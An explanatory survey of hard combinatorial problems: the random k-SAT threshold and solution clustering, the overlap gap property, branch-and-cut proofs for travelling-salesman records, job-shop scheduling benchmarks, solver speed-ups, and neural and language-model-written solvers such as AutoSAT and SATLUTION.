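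In 2026 Gaia Carenini, and shortly afterwards OpenAI, proved that a critical density exists for every clause length from three upwards. *The satisfiability conjecture for random k-SAT formulas* (Gamarnik, 2026) explains OpenAI's proof, which considers adding random clauses with $k$ entries one at a time until the formula has no solution. A new clause can eliminate all the remaining solutions only if each of its variables has the same value in every solution and the clause requires the opposite value. If $f$ of the $n$ variables are fixed in this way, the probability that a new clause eliminates all the solutions is $(f/2n)^k$. The proof shows that $f$ stays small on average, so the number of clauses needed varies little between runs, by about $n^{5/6}$ at most for 3-SAT. It then compares one large formula with two smaller ones to show that the number of clauses needed per variable approaches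 a limit as $n$ grows.

Zakharov (2026) points out in *Threshold existence for random NAE-k-SAT and random hypergraph 2-colourability* that neither proof gives the value of the critical density. For 3-SAT, the value 4.267 is still a prediction.

### Easy, hard, easy

Peter Cheeseman, Bob Kanefsky and William Taylor argued in 1991 that the hard instances of many NP-complete problems lie near a critical value of some simple parameter. In 1992 David Mitchell, Bart Selman and Hector Levesque tested this on random 3-SAT by measuring how much work a backtracking solver did on formulas of different densities. *The Asymptotic Order of the Random k-SAT Threshold* credits their experiments with much of the later popularity of random formulas.

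A DPLL solver guesses values for variables, propagates the consequences and backtracks, but it doesn't learn clauses. *Degrees of Freedom for Critical Random 2-SAT* (2025) reproduces a curve of DPLL's median solving time, based on 10,000 random 3-SAT formulas. Such curves are low at small densities, rise steeply to a peak near the threshold and then fall again. At density 2, a formula has so many solutions that most guesses can still lead to one. At density 10, a few guesses are enough to produce a contradiction, so the solver abandons each wrong branch early. Near the threshold, the solver goes deep into branches before they fail, and few or none lead to a solution.

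Formulas past the peak are easier than those at the peak, but they are still hard. Vašek Chvátal and Endre Szemerédi proved in 1988 that at any fixed density sufficiently far above the threshold, a random formula almost certainly has no solution, and every resolution proof of this has length at least exponential in $n$. A CDCL solver therefore needs exponential time on these formulas. Solving time falls past the peak because the exponent shrinks as the density rises.

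Like Haken's theorem on pigeonhole formulas, this result needs no unproven assumption but covers only solvers that rely on resolution. Nobody has shown that random formulas are hard for every algorithm, even assuming P ≠ NP, which concerns only the worst case.

### Clusters and frozen variables

Below the threshold, solutions almost certainly exist, but finding one can be difficult. Physicists studied this problem with methods they had developed for disordered magnets, and found that the arrangement of the solutions changes well before the solutions disappear.

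At low densities, nearly all solutions form one connected region, where a solver could move between any two solutions by flipping a few variables at a time. For 3-SAT, this region breaks into separate *clusters* at a density of about 3.86. Solutions in different clusters differ in a constant fraction of the variables, and any path between them passes through settings that violate many clauses. This describes nearly all solutions, but Gamarnik (2021), in *The Overlap Gap Property*, warns that a tiny fraction may lie outside the clusters or connect them. An algorithm doesn't pick solutions uniformly at random, so it could find these exceptional solutions every time.

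Clusters can also contain *frozen variables*, which have the same value in every solution in the cluster but may have a different value in other clusters. A solver that sets a frozen variable wrongly rules out every solution in that cluster, and it may not detect the mistake until much later.

Marc Mézard, Giorgio Parisi and Riccardo Zecchina designed *survey propagation* for this situation. Each clause $a$ sends each of its variables $i$ a number

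$$\eta_{a \to i} = \prod_{j \in a,\; j \neq i} P_{j \to a},$$

where $P_{j \to a}$ is the estimated probability that the other clauses force variable $j$ to the value that doesn't satisfy $a$. The product estimates the share of clusters in which clause $a$ depends on variable $i$ alone. The program updates all these numbers until they settle, fixes a variable with a strong preference for one value, simplifies the formula and starts again. The calculation treats the network of clauses and variables as a tree. Large random formulas come close to that because their loops are long, but small ones have short loops that can stop the numbers from settling.

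In *Benchmarking Graph Neural Networks in Solving Hard Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, Skenderi, Buffoni and colleagues (2026) estimated the density up to which survey propagation and four other methods usually solve large random formulas. Two of the methods, NeuroSAT and QuerySAT, are graph neural networks. Like survey propagation, they pass numbers between clauses and variables, but they learn the update rule from training formulas. Focused Metropolis search, a much simpler method, picks a random violated clause and a random variable in it, then flips the variable if that reduces the number of violated clauses. If the flip would increase the number, the method still makes it with a small probability that falls with each extra violation.

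| | 3-SAT | 4-SAT |
|---|---|---|
| *Clusters appear* | 3.86 | 9.38 |
| NeuroSAT | 3.8 | at most about 8.1 |
| QuerySAT | 4.1 | 9.1 |
| Simulated annealing | 4.1 | 9.5 |
| Survey propagation | 4.2 | 9.7 |
| Focused Metropolis search | 4.2 | 9.8 |
| *Solutions disappear* | 4.267 | 9.931 |

All three classical methods continue to work well after clusters appear, so clustering by itself doesn't stop them when clauses are short. The learned solvers fall behind on 4-SAT, where both stop working well before clusters appear. This is partly because they trained on formulas with at most 256 variables and got worse on larger ones, but they also did worse at sizes they had trained on. Among 4-SAT formulas of up to 256 variables that at least one method could solve, focused Metropolis search solved 95%, QuerySAT 67% and NeuroSAT 48%. On formulas with 1,024 variables at density 9.4, QuerySAT took more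 than five minutes on average and focused Metropolis search took four seconds.

### The overlap gap

With longer clauses, algorithms stop working much further from the threshold. Solutions exist up to a density of roughly $2^k \ln 2$, but according to *Fast Almost-Uniform Sampling of Random k-SAT Solutions* (He, Li and Yang, 2026), the best search algorithm with a proven guarantee works only up to about $2^k \ln k / k$. For clauses with 20 entries (k = 20), these formulas give about 727,000 and 157,000 clauses per variable, though both are exact only in the limit of long clauses. Clusters of solutions also appear at roughly the lower density.

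One possible explanation is the *overlap gap property*. A problem has this property if any two of its solutions or near-solutions are either close together or far apart, never in between. Theorists use it to rule out *stable* algorithms, whose answers change only slightly when the input changes slightly.

Suppose that replacing one clause of a formula changes at most 5% of the variables in an algorithm's answer. We start with a random formula, replace its clauses one at a time until none of the originals remain, and run the algorithm on each formula. Suppose also that no solution to the first formula differs from a solution to any later one in between 20% and 30% of the variables, and that every solution to the last formula differs from every solution to the first in more than 30%. If the algorithm solved every formula, its last answer would differ from its first in more than 30% of the variables.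 The difference grows by at most five percentage points per replacement, so some intermediate answer would differ from the first in between 20% and 30%, which is impossible for a solution. The algorithm must therefore fail on at least one formula in the sequence.

Near the algorithmic limit, theorists need versions of the overlap gap property that compare many solutions at once. In *The Algorithmic Phase Transition of Random k-SAT for Low Degree Polynomials* (2021), Bresler and Huang used one to prove that algorithms that compute their answers as low-degree polynomials of the input fail at clause densities above a constant multiple of $2^k \ln k / k$. Other proofs show that survey propagation, which succeeds on 3-SAT, fails for long clauses at densities in the same range. Whether all polynomial-time algorithms fail there is still open, according to He and colleagues.

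The binary perceptron, another random problem, has a similar gap. The task is to set each variable to $+1$ or $-1$ so that a list of random linear inequalities holds. Physicists predict that solutions exist up to about 0.833 inequalities per variable. *Online Algorithms Cannot Find Isolated Perceptron Solutions* (2026) reports a result by Jo and Lee that online algorithms, which must set each variable before they see the data for the next, stop finding solutions somewhere between 0.327 and 0.367 inequalities per variable.

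### Random XOR formulas

Random XOR formulas have the same kind of landscape as random 3-SAT, but they are easy to solve. Each constraint is an equation modulo 2 on three variables, such as $x + y + z = 1$, where 1 means true and 0 means false.

A variable that occurs in only one equation can always take whatever value that equation needs, so the equation can be set aside. Repeating this step until no such variable remains shows how the solutions cluster. Below about 0.818 equations per variable, almost nothing is left. Above that density, a large core survives in which every variable occurs at least twice. The core's solutions lie far apart, and each becomes the centre of a cluster when the removed equations are added back. *Mean field theory of spin glasses* (2010) notes that a fixed fraction of the variables is frozen in every cluster. The solutions disappear at about 0.918 equations per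 variable, according to *Introduction to Phase Transitions in Random Optimization Problems* (2007).

Local search does badly here. *Relaxation and Metastability in the RandomWalkSAT search procedure* reports that a simple random walk, which repeatedly flips variables in violated constraints, gets stuck once there is more than one equation for every three variables. That is less than half the density at which clusters appear.

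Gaussian elimination, the school method for simultaneous equations, solves every such formula in about $n^3$ steps. Adding $x + y + z = 1$ and $x + y + w = 0$ cancels $x$ and $y$ and leaves $z + w = 1$. Repeating this step removes variables until the equations either give a solution directly or produce the contradiction $0 = 1$. The method never moves from one candidate solution to another, so the distance between clusters doesn't matter. The overlap gap argument doesn't apply either, because elimination isn't stable. Changing one equation can alter a large share of the variables in the solution it finds.

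Random XOR formulas are also hard for resolution. Each equation is equivalent to four ordinary clauses. If a large random system has no solution, proving this from the clauses by resolution almost always takes an exponentially long proof, although adding equations gives a short one.

Li and Schramm (2024), in *Some easy optimization problems have the overlap-gap property*, found a counterexample without the extensive algebraic structure that led many researchers to dismiss XOR as a special case. They studied the shortest route between two nodes in a random network and proved that any two nearly shortest routes are either almost identical or share hardly any links. The problem therefore has the overlap gap property, yet the standard shortest-path algorithms taught to undergraduates solve it quickly.

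Li and Schramm also showed that a low-degree polynomial finds the nearly shortest routes with high probability. This is possible because the usual overlap gap proofs rule out only algorithms that almost never fail. A follow-up two months later extended the proofs to algorithms with a moderate success rate for some problems, including finding large sets of unconnected nodes in a random network. The overlap gap is still good evidence against stable algorithms on such problems, but much weaker evidence that no fast algorithm exists, since a successful method might be unstable, as elimination is.

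### What carries over to industrial formulas

Random formulas show that hard instances don't have to be contrived. A random formula near the satisfiability threshold can be too hard for a solver that handles industrial formulas thousands of times larger.

A formula's density is a poor measure of its difficulty outside the distribution for which theorists calculated the threshold. For example, a hard random formula with 500 variables and 2,133 clauses has a density of about 4.27. Adding 10,000 clauses, each with three new variables of its own, lowers the density to about 0.4, but the formula remains as hard as before because the new clauses are trivial to satisfy. Industrial formulas mix easy and difficult parts in much the same way, which helps explain why density predicts their solving times so poorly.

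Researchers have tried to make random formulas more like industrial ones. In a uniform random formula, most variables occur a similar number of times. In some families of industrial formulas, a few variables occur very often and most occur rarely, roughly following a power law. Friedrich and Rothenberger describe experiments on random formulas with this feature. Solvers designed for industrial problems solve them faster than uniform random formulas but more slowly than real industrial ones, and near the threshold the median time still seems to grow exponentially. Like community structure, a power law isn't enough by itself to make a formula easy.

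## Routes and schedules solved to proven optimality

To solve an optimisation problem such as finding the shortest delivery route, a program has to find a good answer and then prove that no better one exists, whereas a SAT solver can stop as soon as it finds a solution. The proof is often the harder part. For a tour of 81,998 bars in South Korea, a heuristic found the best route within days, but the University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Computation* reports that the proof took about two more months.

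### Branch and cut on six towns

*Branch and cut* is the standard way to prove that a tour is shortest. In a small example, towns A, B and C are on the west bank of a river and D, E and F are on the east. Any two towns on the same bank are 3 km apart. The only crossings are three 5 km bridges, which join A to D, B to E and C to F. A tour must visit each town exactly once and return to its start.

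The solver gives every road a number, 1 if the tour uses it and 0 if not. The numbers on the roads at each town must add up to 2, because a tour enters and leaves every town once. The solver then also allows fractions between 0 and 1, which turns the task into a *linear program* that computers can solve quickly even with millions of variables. Every tour still satisfies the rules of this easier problem, called a *relaxation*, so the lowest total length under those rules is a lower bound on the length of the shortest tour.

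Here the bound is 18 km. The solution uses all six roads along the banks and no bridges, which makes two separate triangles instead of a tour. But any tour has to cross the river at least twice, so the solver adds the rule

$$x_{AD} + x_{BE} + x_{CF} \ge 2.$$

This is a *subtour constraint*, and adding it *cuts* the two triangles out of the relaxation without removing any tour. Each way of dividing the cities into two groups gives one such constraint. There are far too many to list, so the solver adds only those its current solution violates.

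The six towns need 6 units of road. If $b$ of these are bridges, the length is $3(6-b) + 5b = 18 + 2b$, which is at least 22 km now that $b \ge 2$. The tour A–B–C–F–E–D–A is 22 km long, so no tour is shorter.

Cuts don't always finish the job. Suppose the bridges are only 1 km long. The length is then $18 - 2b$, and the relaxation uses all three bridges for a total of 12 km. Each town needs one more unit, which it gets from two half-roads along its bank. This solution satisfies every subtour constraint but isn't a tour, so the solver *branches*. It picks a road with a fractional number, say A–B, and considers two cases:

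- If the tour doesn't use A–B, then A and B must each use both of their remaining roads. This forces the whole tour, A–C–B–E–F–D–A, which is 14 km long.
- If the tour uses A–B, then A and B have one unit left each. C needs two units and gets at most one from its bridge, so A and B must supply at least one. That leaves at most one for their own two bridges. So $b \le 2$, and the length is at least 14 km.

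Neither case allows a tour shorter than 14 km, so the 14 km tour in the first case is optimal. On larger maps, the solver adds cuts within each case and branches again where necessary. It drops any case whose lower bound reaches the length of the best known tour.

A better cut would have made branching unnecessary. A tour crosses the river an even number of times, so it can use at most two of the three bridges. Adding this cut, $b \le 2$, gives 14 km immediately. It is a *comb inequality*, one of a family of cuts that solvers use heavily on large maps.

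### From 49 cities to 85,900

George Dantzig, Ray Fulkerson and Selmer Johnson introduced the cutting-plane method in 1954 to find the shortest tour of 49 US cities. The largest solved instance then grew to 120 cities in 1977, 2,392 in 1987, 13,509 in 1998 and 24,978 in 2004, according to the University of Waterloo's *24978 Swedish Cities*. In 2006 a team using the solver Concorde solved an 85,900-point instance from chip design. In 2022 the University of Waterloo's *Optimal 85,900-Point Tour* still listed it as the largest solved instance.

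That computation took more than 136 years of processor time, so few people could repeat it. *Certification of an optimal TSP tour through 85,900 cities* (Applegate, Bixby and colleagues, 2009) therefore presents a proof that a much simpler program can check. The proof works because a linear program's lower bound comes with a short justification. In the example with 5 km bridges, we can multiply each town's equation by 1.5 and the subtour constraint by 2, then add them all. The left side then counts each bank road three times and each bridge five times, which gives the tour's length. The right side is 18 + 4 = 22, so no tour can be shorter than 22 km.

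Applegate and colleagues stored multipliers of this kind for every case at the end of the search. With 18,312 added constraints, the relaxation alone gave a lower bound within 0.0007% of the tour's length. This ruled out all but 265,259 of the 3.7 billion possible links, because any tour using one of the others would be no better than the best known. Branching closed the rest of the gap. The checker ran for about 569 hours and spent nearly all of that time confirming that 826 unusual cuts were valid. It checked the bounds for all the final cases in 70 seconds.

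Later records use travel times or distances on real roads and paths. The University of Waterloo's *Shortest-possible walking tour to 81,998 bars in South Korea* describes the largest of these, a 178-day walk that cannot be shortened by even a second by visiting the bars in a different order.

| Tour | Solved | Subproblems in the search | Processor time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49,603 US historic sites | 2016 | 830,505 | 231 years |
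| 49,687 UK pubs | 2018 | 557,271 | 250 years |
| 57,912 Dutch monuments | 2021 | 386,025 | 97 years |
| 40,426 Japanese shops | 2024 | 113,651 | 43 years |
| 81,998 Korean bars | 2025 | 2,121 | 44 years |

For the Korean tour, the team spent longer looking for cuts and tested 16 ways of splitting the problem before each branch. This made the search tiny, although the team wondered whether it had just been lucky with this map. It couldn't do enough runs to find out.

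For larger instances, tours have been proven close to optimal but not optimal. The University of Waterloo's *World TSP* gives a tour of 1,904,711 towns and cities that is at most 0.0471% longer than the shortest. Yuichi Nagata found it in October 2025 by shortening a 7.5-million-kilometre route by 44 metres, but the lower bound dates from 2007. A tour of 2,079,471 stars has a smaller gap of 0.00074%, according to the University of Waterloo's *Finding a very-close-to-optimal tour through 2,079,471 stars* (2020).

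### What theory guarantees for tours

No known polynomial-time algorithm guarantees gaps close to these on every map. If the distances are *metric*, meaning that going through a third city is never a shortcut, the Christofides–Serdyukov algorithm from the 1970s guarantees a tour at most 50% longer than the shortest. Theorists improved this guarantee only very slightly in 2020, according to Wikipedia's *Travelling salesman problem*. Marek Karpinski, Michael Lampis and Richard Schmied proved in 2013 that guaranteeing a factor below 123/122, or about 0.8% above the shortest, is NP-hard.

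The traveling salesman problem is easier to approximate in theory when the cities are points in the plane. In 1996 Sanjeev Arora and Joseph Mitchell independently found *approximation schemes* for this case, which guarantee a tour within any chosen percentage of the shortest in polynomial time. Arora's method divides the plane into nested squares, lets the tour cross their edges only at a few fixed points, and combines the best partial routes from small squares into larger ones. Its running time is about $n(\log n)^{c/\varepsilon}$, where $c$ is a constant and $\varepsilon$ is the permitted excess. For an excess of 0.05%, the exponent is $2{,}000c$, which makes the method too slow to use at that precision.

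The largest solved instances are similar in size despite the theoretical difference between the plane and general metrics. Concorde solved 85,900 points in the plane and 81,998 on a road map, where the approximation scheme for the plane does not apply. Its success depends on how tight the relaxation is for the particular map, which neither theorem covers.

### Job shops

Solvers have been much less successful at scheduling. In the *job-shop problem*, each job is a fixed sequence of operations, and each operation needs a particular machine for a given time without interruption. A machine can handle only one operation at a time. The usual aim is to minimise the *makespan*, the time at which the last job finishes.

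In 1963 Fisher and Thompson published an instance with ten jobs and ten machines. The jobs can be ordered on the machines in $(10!)^{10}$, or about $4 \times 10^{65}$, ways, though many of these contradict the order of operations within the jobs. Nobody could prove which schedule was shortest until 1989, when Jacques Carlier and Éric Pinson showed that the minimum is 930 time units. Solvers now prove this in under a minute, according to *JSPLib*, a benchmark collection maintained by ScheduleOpt, the company that makes the solver OptalCP.

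ScheduleOpt lists 100 of its 332 ordinary job-shop instances as open, meaning that nobody has proved a schedule optimal for them. They include 12 of the 80 that Éric Taillard published in 1993 and 45 of the 80 that Demirkol, Mehta and Uzsoy published in 1998. Some are small, such as one of Taillard's with 20 jobs and 20 machines. The optimality gaps on Taillard's 12 open instances range from 0.6% to 4.1%.

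An instance's difficulty depends more on the ratio of jobs to machines than on its size. Solvers need less than a minute for 1,000 jobs on ten machines, or ten jobs on 1,000 machines. With 100 jobs on 100 machines, the best known schedules are 20% to 27% longer than the best lower bounds. A likely reason is that when jobs far outnumber machines, the busiest machine always has a job ready, so the schedule can be as short as that machine's total workload. When machines far outnumber jobs, the longest job can run with hardly any waiting. In both cases, a simple lower bound matches the schedule and proves it optimal. When the numbers are similar, jobs and machines both have to wait, so even the best schedule is longer than either bound.

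Language models have recently written solvers that closed some open instances. Albrecht, Frazzon and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-written heuristics versus commercial solvers on unsolved job-shop benchmark instances*, gave the coding agent Claude Code an instance with 100 jobs and 1,000 machines. The solver it wrote improved the best known schedules for all ten instances of that shape and proved two of them optimal. Given equal time on the same workstation, its schedules were at most 1.8% above the lower bound, compared with 2.6% to 5.8% for the commercial solver CP Optimizer. However, the agent's solver was specialised, and CP Optimizer did better on a set of instances in which robots carry jobs between machines and processing takes much longer than travel.

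### Constraint programming with learned clauses

Linear relaxations work well for tours but badly for job shops. Suppose operations P and Q need the same machine for 4 and 3 hours. To express that one must finish before the other starts, an integer program uses a variable $y$ that is 1 if P goes first and 0 if Q does:

$$s_Q \ge s_P + 4 - 100(1-y), \qquad s_P \ge s_Q + 3 - 100y,$$

where $s_P$ and $s_Q$ are starting times. The large number 100 switches off whichever rule doesn't apply. But if the relaxation sets $y = \tfrac12$, both rules are switched off and both operations can start at time 0. The lower bound then ignores the conflict between them.

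*Constraint programming* works directly with the possible starting times. Suppose Q has to start between hours 1 and 3. P can't go first, because it would occupy the machine until at least hour 4. So Q goes first, and P can't start before hour 4. The solver applies a rule called *no-overlap* to make deductions like this for all the operations on a machine. When no deductions remain, the solver guesses and continues.

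Modern solvers combine this with the clause learning of SAT solvers. They treat a statement such as "$s_P \ge 4$" as a true-or-false variable and record the reason for each deduction as a clause:

$$\lnot(s_Q \ge 1) \lor \lnot(s_Q \le 3) \lor (s_P \ge 4).$$

When the guesses lead to a contradiction, the solver resolves these clauses to learn a new one, as in CDCL. The technique is called *lazy clause generation* because the solver creates variables and clauses only when it needs them. To prove a schedule optimal, the solver can require a makespan one unit shorter and derive a contradiction.

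CP-SAT, part of Google's free OR-Tools package, uses this method. Coupvent des Graviers, Kobrosly and colleagues (2025) used it to close two of Taillard's instances in *Updating Lower and Upper Bounds for the Job-Shop Scheduling Problem Test Instances*, with a simple model and 48 parallel search processes. For one instance, they raised the lower bound from 1,790 to 1,791, the length of the best known schedule. For the other, they found a schedule of 1,997, which matched the known lower bound. They warn that a solver bug could make a lower bound wrong, since they had no separately checkable proof like the one for the 85,900-point tour.

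In the MiniZinc Challenge, solvers compete on problems written in a common modelling language. According to MiniZinc (2026), CP-SAT won gold in four of that year's five categories, all except local search. The commercial solvers Gurobi, CPLEX and CP Optimizer weren't eligible for prizes because the organisers had entered them.

Other solvers outperform CP-SAT on some problems. On one of Taillard's easier job shops, ScheduleOpt measured 12 seconds for its own solver, OptalCP, and 352 for CP-SAT. The Pseudo-Boolean Competition (2026) tested solvers on linear inequalities over variables that are 0 or 1, allowing an hour for each instance. Of 585 optimisation instances, CP-SAT finished 230 on one core, and the winner, Local-PB, finished 369. At least one solver finished 444 of them.

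Some of these solvers reason by adding inequalities, which makes the pigeonhole formulas from the section on SAT solvers easy. Suppose 11 pigeons must each have a hole, and each of ten holes can contain at most one pigeon. Adding the inequalities for the pigeons gives a total of at least 11 pigeons in holes, while adding those for the holes gives at most ten, a contradiction.

### How much of the progress is software?

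In *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (2022), Koch, Berthold and colleagues ran old and new integer-programming solvers on the same modern computer, using the fastest solver of each generation for each instance. On instances that both generations solved within a day, the new software was about 50 times faster on average. Old code ran about 20 times faster on the modern computer than on a Pentium III, so software and hardware together gave a speedup of about 1,000 times. For linear programs, the new software was only nine times faster.

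These averages leave out instances that the old solvers couldn't finish. On 149 of the 240 instances in MIPLIB 2017, a standard collection, no old solver finished within a day on the modern computer, but at least one new solver did, in 123 cases within ten minutes. Including such instances makes the average speed-up depend heavily on the time limit and the penalty for failure. By changing these two settings, Koch and colleagues got factors from 37 to 8,125 from the same collection. This is a reason for caution about larger claims, such as the speed-up of three to six orders of magnitude since the early 2000s given in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026).

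The biggest gains came from avoiding search. One instance took an old solver 28,354 subproblems and 32 hours on the Pentium III, while a new solver on the modern computer finished it in under three seconds without branching. Another instance still needed about 190,000 subproblems, and its 57-fold speed-up came mostly from hardware. In the latest results from Mittelmann (2026), *Benchmarking Optimization Software*, the best of five listed solvers finished 219 of the 240 MIPLIB instances within two hours each.

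### Where solvers time out

Jeremy Kun, who used integer-programming solvers to plan data centres at Google, denies that NP-hard problems are "basically solved". In *NP-hard does not mean easy* (2023), from his newsletter Halfspace, he describes an attempt to put the whole plan into one model, which quickly became too large for the best solvers to handle in about 12 hours.

The model also had numerical problems because its quantities ranged from the cost of a memory stick to the power use of all Google's data centres. When ratios between such numbers fall below about $10^{-16}$, rounding errors send the search in the wrong direction. Even a tiny optimality gap can hide bad decisions. In a \$10 billion plan, a gap of 0.01% is \$1 million, enough to hide thousands of poor choices about individual parts. Kun reports that the teams responsible for small decisions complained about this, and that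 closing the last 0.01% requires something close to brute-force search.

NP-hardness doesn't cause all of these difficulties. Rounding errors and size also affect linear programs, which can be solved in polynomial time. Koch and colleagues mention one with 29 million variables that took 139 days to solve in 2009. But Kun's point about the last 0.01% fits the tour records, where closing a gap of 0.0007% still required branching.

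He also doubts that many people need to solve the pure travelling salesman problem, compared with the number who need to solve packing and scheduling problems. Delivery firms usually have several vehicles, limited loads and customers who are at home only at certain times. Routing problems with these features become difficult at much smaller sizes. In November 2026, CVRPLib's *Updates* recorded a better solution to a benchmark with time windows and only 167 locations.

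Users respond by changing the problem or the solver. Package managers, which choose compatible versions of software, could in principle use any SAT solver, but Kun says existing ones were too slow. PubGrub's developers wrote their own clause-learning solver so they could add rules specific to software packages. Researchers who scheduled ranger patrols against poachers split their integer programs into smaller ones. Kun's team at Google did the same, settling the large decisions about a building before the details of each server rack. The solver could then find an optimal answer to each part, but this didn't prove that the whole plan was optimal, because the early decisions sometimes ruled out better choices later.

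## Learned heuristics compared with classical solvers

People devised the rules used by the solvers described so far. Machine learning can take over this work in several ways. A neural network can output a solution directly or guide a classical solver's search, and a language model can rewrite the solver's code. Networks that output solutions still do much worse than classical programs on large, realistic instances. Language models that write code have been more successful, and for narrow families of formulas they now produce solvers several times faster than the best general ones.

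### Networks that output a solution

Oriol Vinyals, Meire Fortunato and Navdeep Jaitly introduced *pointer networks* in 2015. Such a network takes the coordinates of a set of cities and builds a tour one city at a time. At each step it gives every remaining city $j$ a score $u_j$, which depends on the city's position and the tour so far, and converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p_j = \frac{e^{u_j}}{\sum_k e^{u_k}}.$$

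The program moves to a city to which the network gives a high probability, then repeats the step. During training, the network learns to give a high probability to the next city in a good example tour. Later researchers trained networks without examples by rewarding them for short tours.

Early studies commonly used maps with at most 100 cities. DIFUSCO, a 2023 system that scores all the links on a map together, handles up to 10,000, and another recent system handles 100,000. *FrontierCO* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 learned solvers with strong classical ones on eight optimisation problems, using instances from competitions and public libraries. Each solver had one processor core and an hour per instance, and the neural ones also had a graphics card.

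The learned solver LEHD had a reported average gap of 0.72% on a standard set of random maps. Its gap was 10% on 29 maps from the libraries, with 1,002 to 18,512 cities, and 77% on 19 harder maps, with 10,000 to 10 million cities. The 77% probably comes mostly from maps where LEHD produced no tour. Feng and colleagues count each failure as a gap of 100%, and by their measure a finished tour would have to be more than four times the best known length to score 77%.

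LEHD runs its network once for every city it adds. The largest map has 10 million cities, so each pass would have to take 0.36 milliseconds for LEHD to finish within an hour. It returned no tour for that map. Neural solvers also ran out of memory on four of the eight problems.

Quality also falls because the maps differ from those in training. Earlier studies typically trained and tested on random maps of one size, such as 1,000 cities. If we scatter $n$ cities at random over a square with sides of length 1, the average distance from a city to its nearest neighbour is about $1/(2\sqrt{n})$. This is 0.016 for 1,000 cities and 0.00016 for 10 million. A network trained on the smaller maps may never have had to distinguish such short distances. Real maps also contain clusters and grids that random ones lack.

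Feng and colleagues removed the neural networks from two programs to measure how much the networks contributed. One was DIFUSCO, which becomes 2-opt without its network. 2-opt is a simple method that swaps pairs of links whenever this shortens the tour. The other was SCIP, an integer-programming solver in which a graph neural network chose where to branch.

| Problem | Without the network | With the network | Strong classical solver |
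|---|---|---|---|
| Tours of 1,002 to 18,512 cities | 20.09% (2-opt) | 4.19% (DIFUSCO) | 0.03% (LKH-3) |
| Placing facilities for 1,000 customers | 6.50% (SCIP) | 3.22% (SCIP with network) | 0.00% (Gurobi) |

In both cases, the network greatly improved a weak method, but the result was still far worse than a strong method. Gurobi's zero is partly due to the reference solutions for this problem, which came from Gurobi runs of up to two hours.

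Neural solvers do even worse on problems that don't involve locations on a map. One example is the *maximum independent set* problem, which is to choose as many nodes of a network as possible with no link between any two. A simple greedy algorithm repeatedly takes the node with the fewest remaining links and deletes its neighbours. Maria Chiara Angelini and Federico Ricci-Tersenghi reported in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2022 that modern graph neural networks do worse on this problem than classical greedy algorithms.

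The Steiner tree problem asks for the shortest way to connect a given set of points, and the best solution may need extra junctions. Feng and colleagues trained one graph neural network to predict these junctions on flat maps and another to predict them in general graphs. The flat-map model quickly became accurate, but the other made no progress. Graph neural networks pass information between neighbouring nodes, so they learn local patterns easily. These patterns often show where a junction belongs on a flat map, but in a general graph the answer can depend on distant nodes.

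### Networks that guide a solver

A SAT solver can make millions of guesses in one run, so running a large network before each one would slow it down enormously. Designers therefore use the network rarely or replace it with something much faster. *AutoSAT* (Sun, Ye and colleagues, 2026) surveys several of these designs. NeuroCore periodically overwrites the solver's variable priorities with a network's output. NeuroBack runs its network once, before the search, to predict which value each variable should get first. After training on 120,000 formulas, it helped the solver Kissat solve more inputs from the 2022 and 2023 SAT competitions.

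Kissat_MAB learns during the run and needs no network. It has two rules for choosing the next variable and treats them like slot machines with unknown payouts, a setting known as a *multi-armed bandit*. It selects the rule $i$ with the highest value of

$$\bar{r}_i + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{n_i}},$$

where $\bar{r}_i$ is the rule's average reward so far, $n_i$ is how often the solver has chosen it, $t$ is the total number of choices and $c$ is a constant. The second term favours a rule that the solver has rarely tried. This calculation takes almost no time, and Kissat_MAB ranked near the top of its competition.

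A larger network can be worthwhile when the solver makes only a few important choices. In *cube and conquer*, a program first splits a hard formula into many easier ones by fixing some variables, then solves each separately. *Learning How to Cube* (2026) describes a language model with four billion parameters that chooses the splits. Given five attempts per formula, it solved 53 of 100 hard competition formulas outside its training data. Before it was trained for this task, the same model solved 46. The trained model did better than frontier language models but only matched the best hand-written rule.

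### Language models that rewrite solver code

In code evolution, a language model proposes a change to a program, an automatic evaluator scores the result, and the model uses the score to propose the next change. Google's AlphaEvolve made this approach well known in 2025. The language model does its work before the solver runs, so the finished program contains no network and searches at full speed, which is an important advantage over neural guidance.

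AutoSAT applies this method to the heuristics in EasySAT, a solver with only a few hundred lines of code. The rewritten versions outperformed MiniSat, an older solver, on 12 of 19 collections of formulas, and Kissat on four. Both results hold even against versions of MiniSat and Kissat with automatically tuned settings.

The same group built AutoModSAT, which can rewrite seven heuristics in a larger solver called ModSAT. In *Automatically discovering heuristics in a complex SAT solver with large language models*, Sun, Ye and colleagues (2025) compared AutoModSAT with both untuned and tuned versions of Kissat and CaDiCaL on 11 collections of formulas. AutoModSAT had the best score on eight collections. Its clearest gain was on formulas about assigning a program's variables to processor registers, where it solved 18 of 20 and the best tuned competitor solved eight.

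Some of the other wins came less from the language model. On verification formulas for hash tables and on Minesweeper puzzles, ModSAT was already faster than both tuned rivals before the model changed anything. The tuning was also light, with 50 trials per solver, and on two collections it didn't improve Kissat at all. But tuning could help more than new code. On a collection of 80 permutation puzzles, it raised the number Kissat solved from 65 to 75, while AutoModSAT solved 66.

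Results on optimisation problems vary widely. Feng and colleagues tested three systems in which language models wrote the algorithms. FunSearch produced a program that found better delivery routes for 3,000 to 30,000 customers than HGS, the leading specialised solver. But the three systems' average gaps across all eight problems ranged from 13% to 20%. Their programs mostly combined known methods such as simulated annealing, and the models couldn't reliably predict which combination would work. These systems date from 2023 and 2024. The job-shop solver that Claude Code wrote in 2026 did much better against a commercial rival. *Theory-Driven Modeling and LLM-Guided Evolution for Power System Scheduling* reports that evolved scoring rules for scheduling power stations outperformed Gurobi on realistic benchmarks.

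### SATLUTION

*Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) extended code evolution from single functions to whole solvers with tens of thousands of lines. Its system, SATLUTION, started from five solvers from the 2024 SAT Competition. In each cycle, one Claude model studied the earlier results and planned changes, and another edited the code.

Every new version then had to pass two rounds of checks. The first compiled it and ran it on 115 easy formulas to catch crashes and obvious errors. The second used harder formulas with known answers and checked every assignment and proof, as the competition does.

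Versions that passed ran on all 400 formulas from the 2024 competition. Each evaluation took about an hour on 800 processor nodes, so 70 would take 56,000 node-hours, or more than six years on a single node. Over about 70 cycles, the system automatically discarded 11 versions that crashed on some formulas, four that failed the correctness checks and nine that were much slower than their predecessors.

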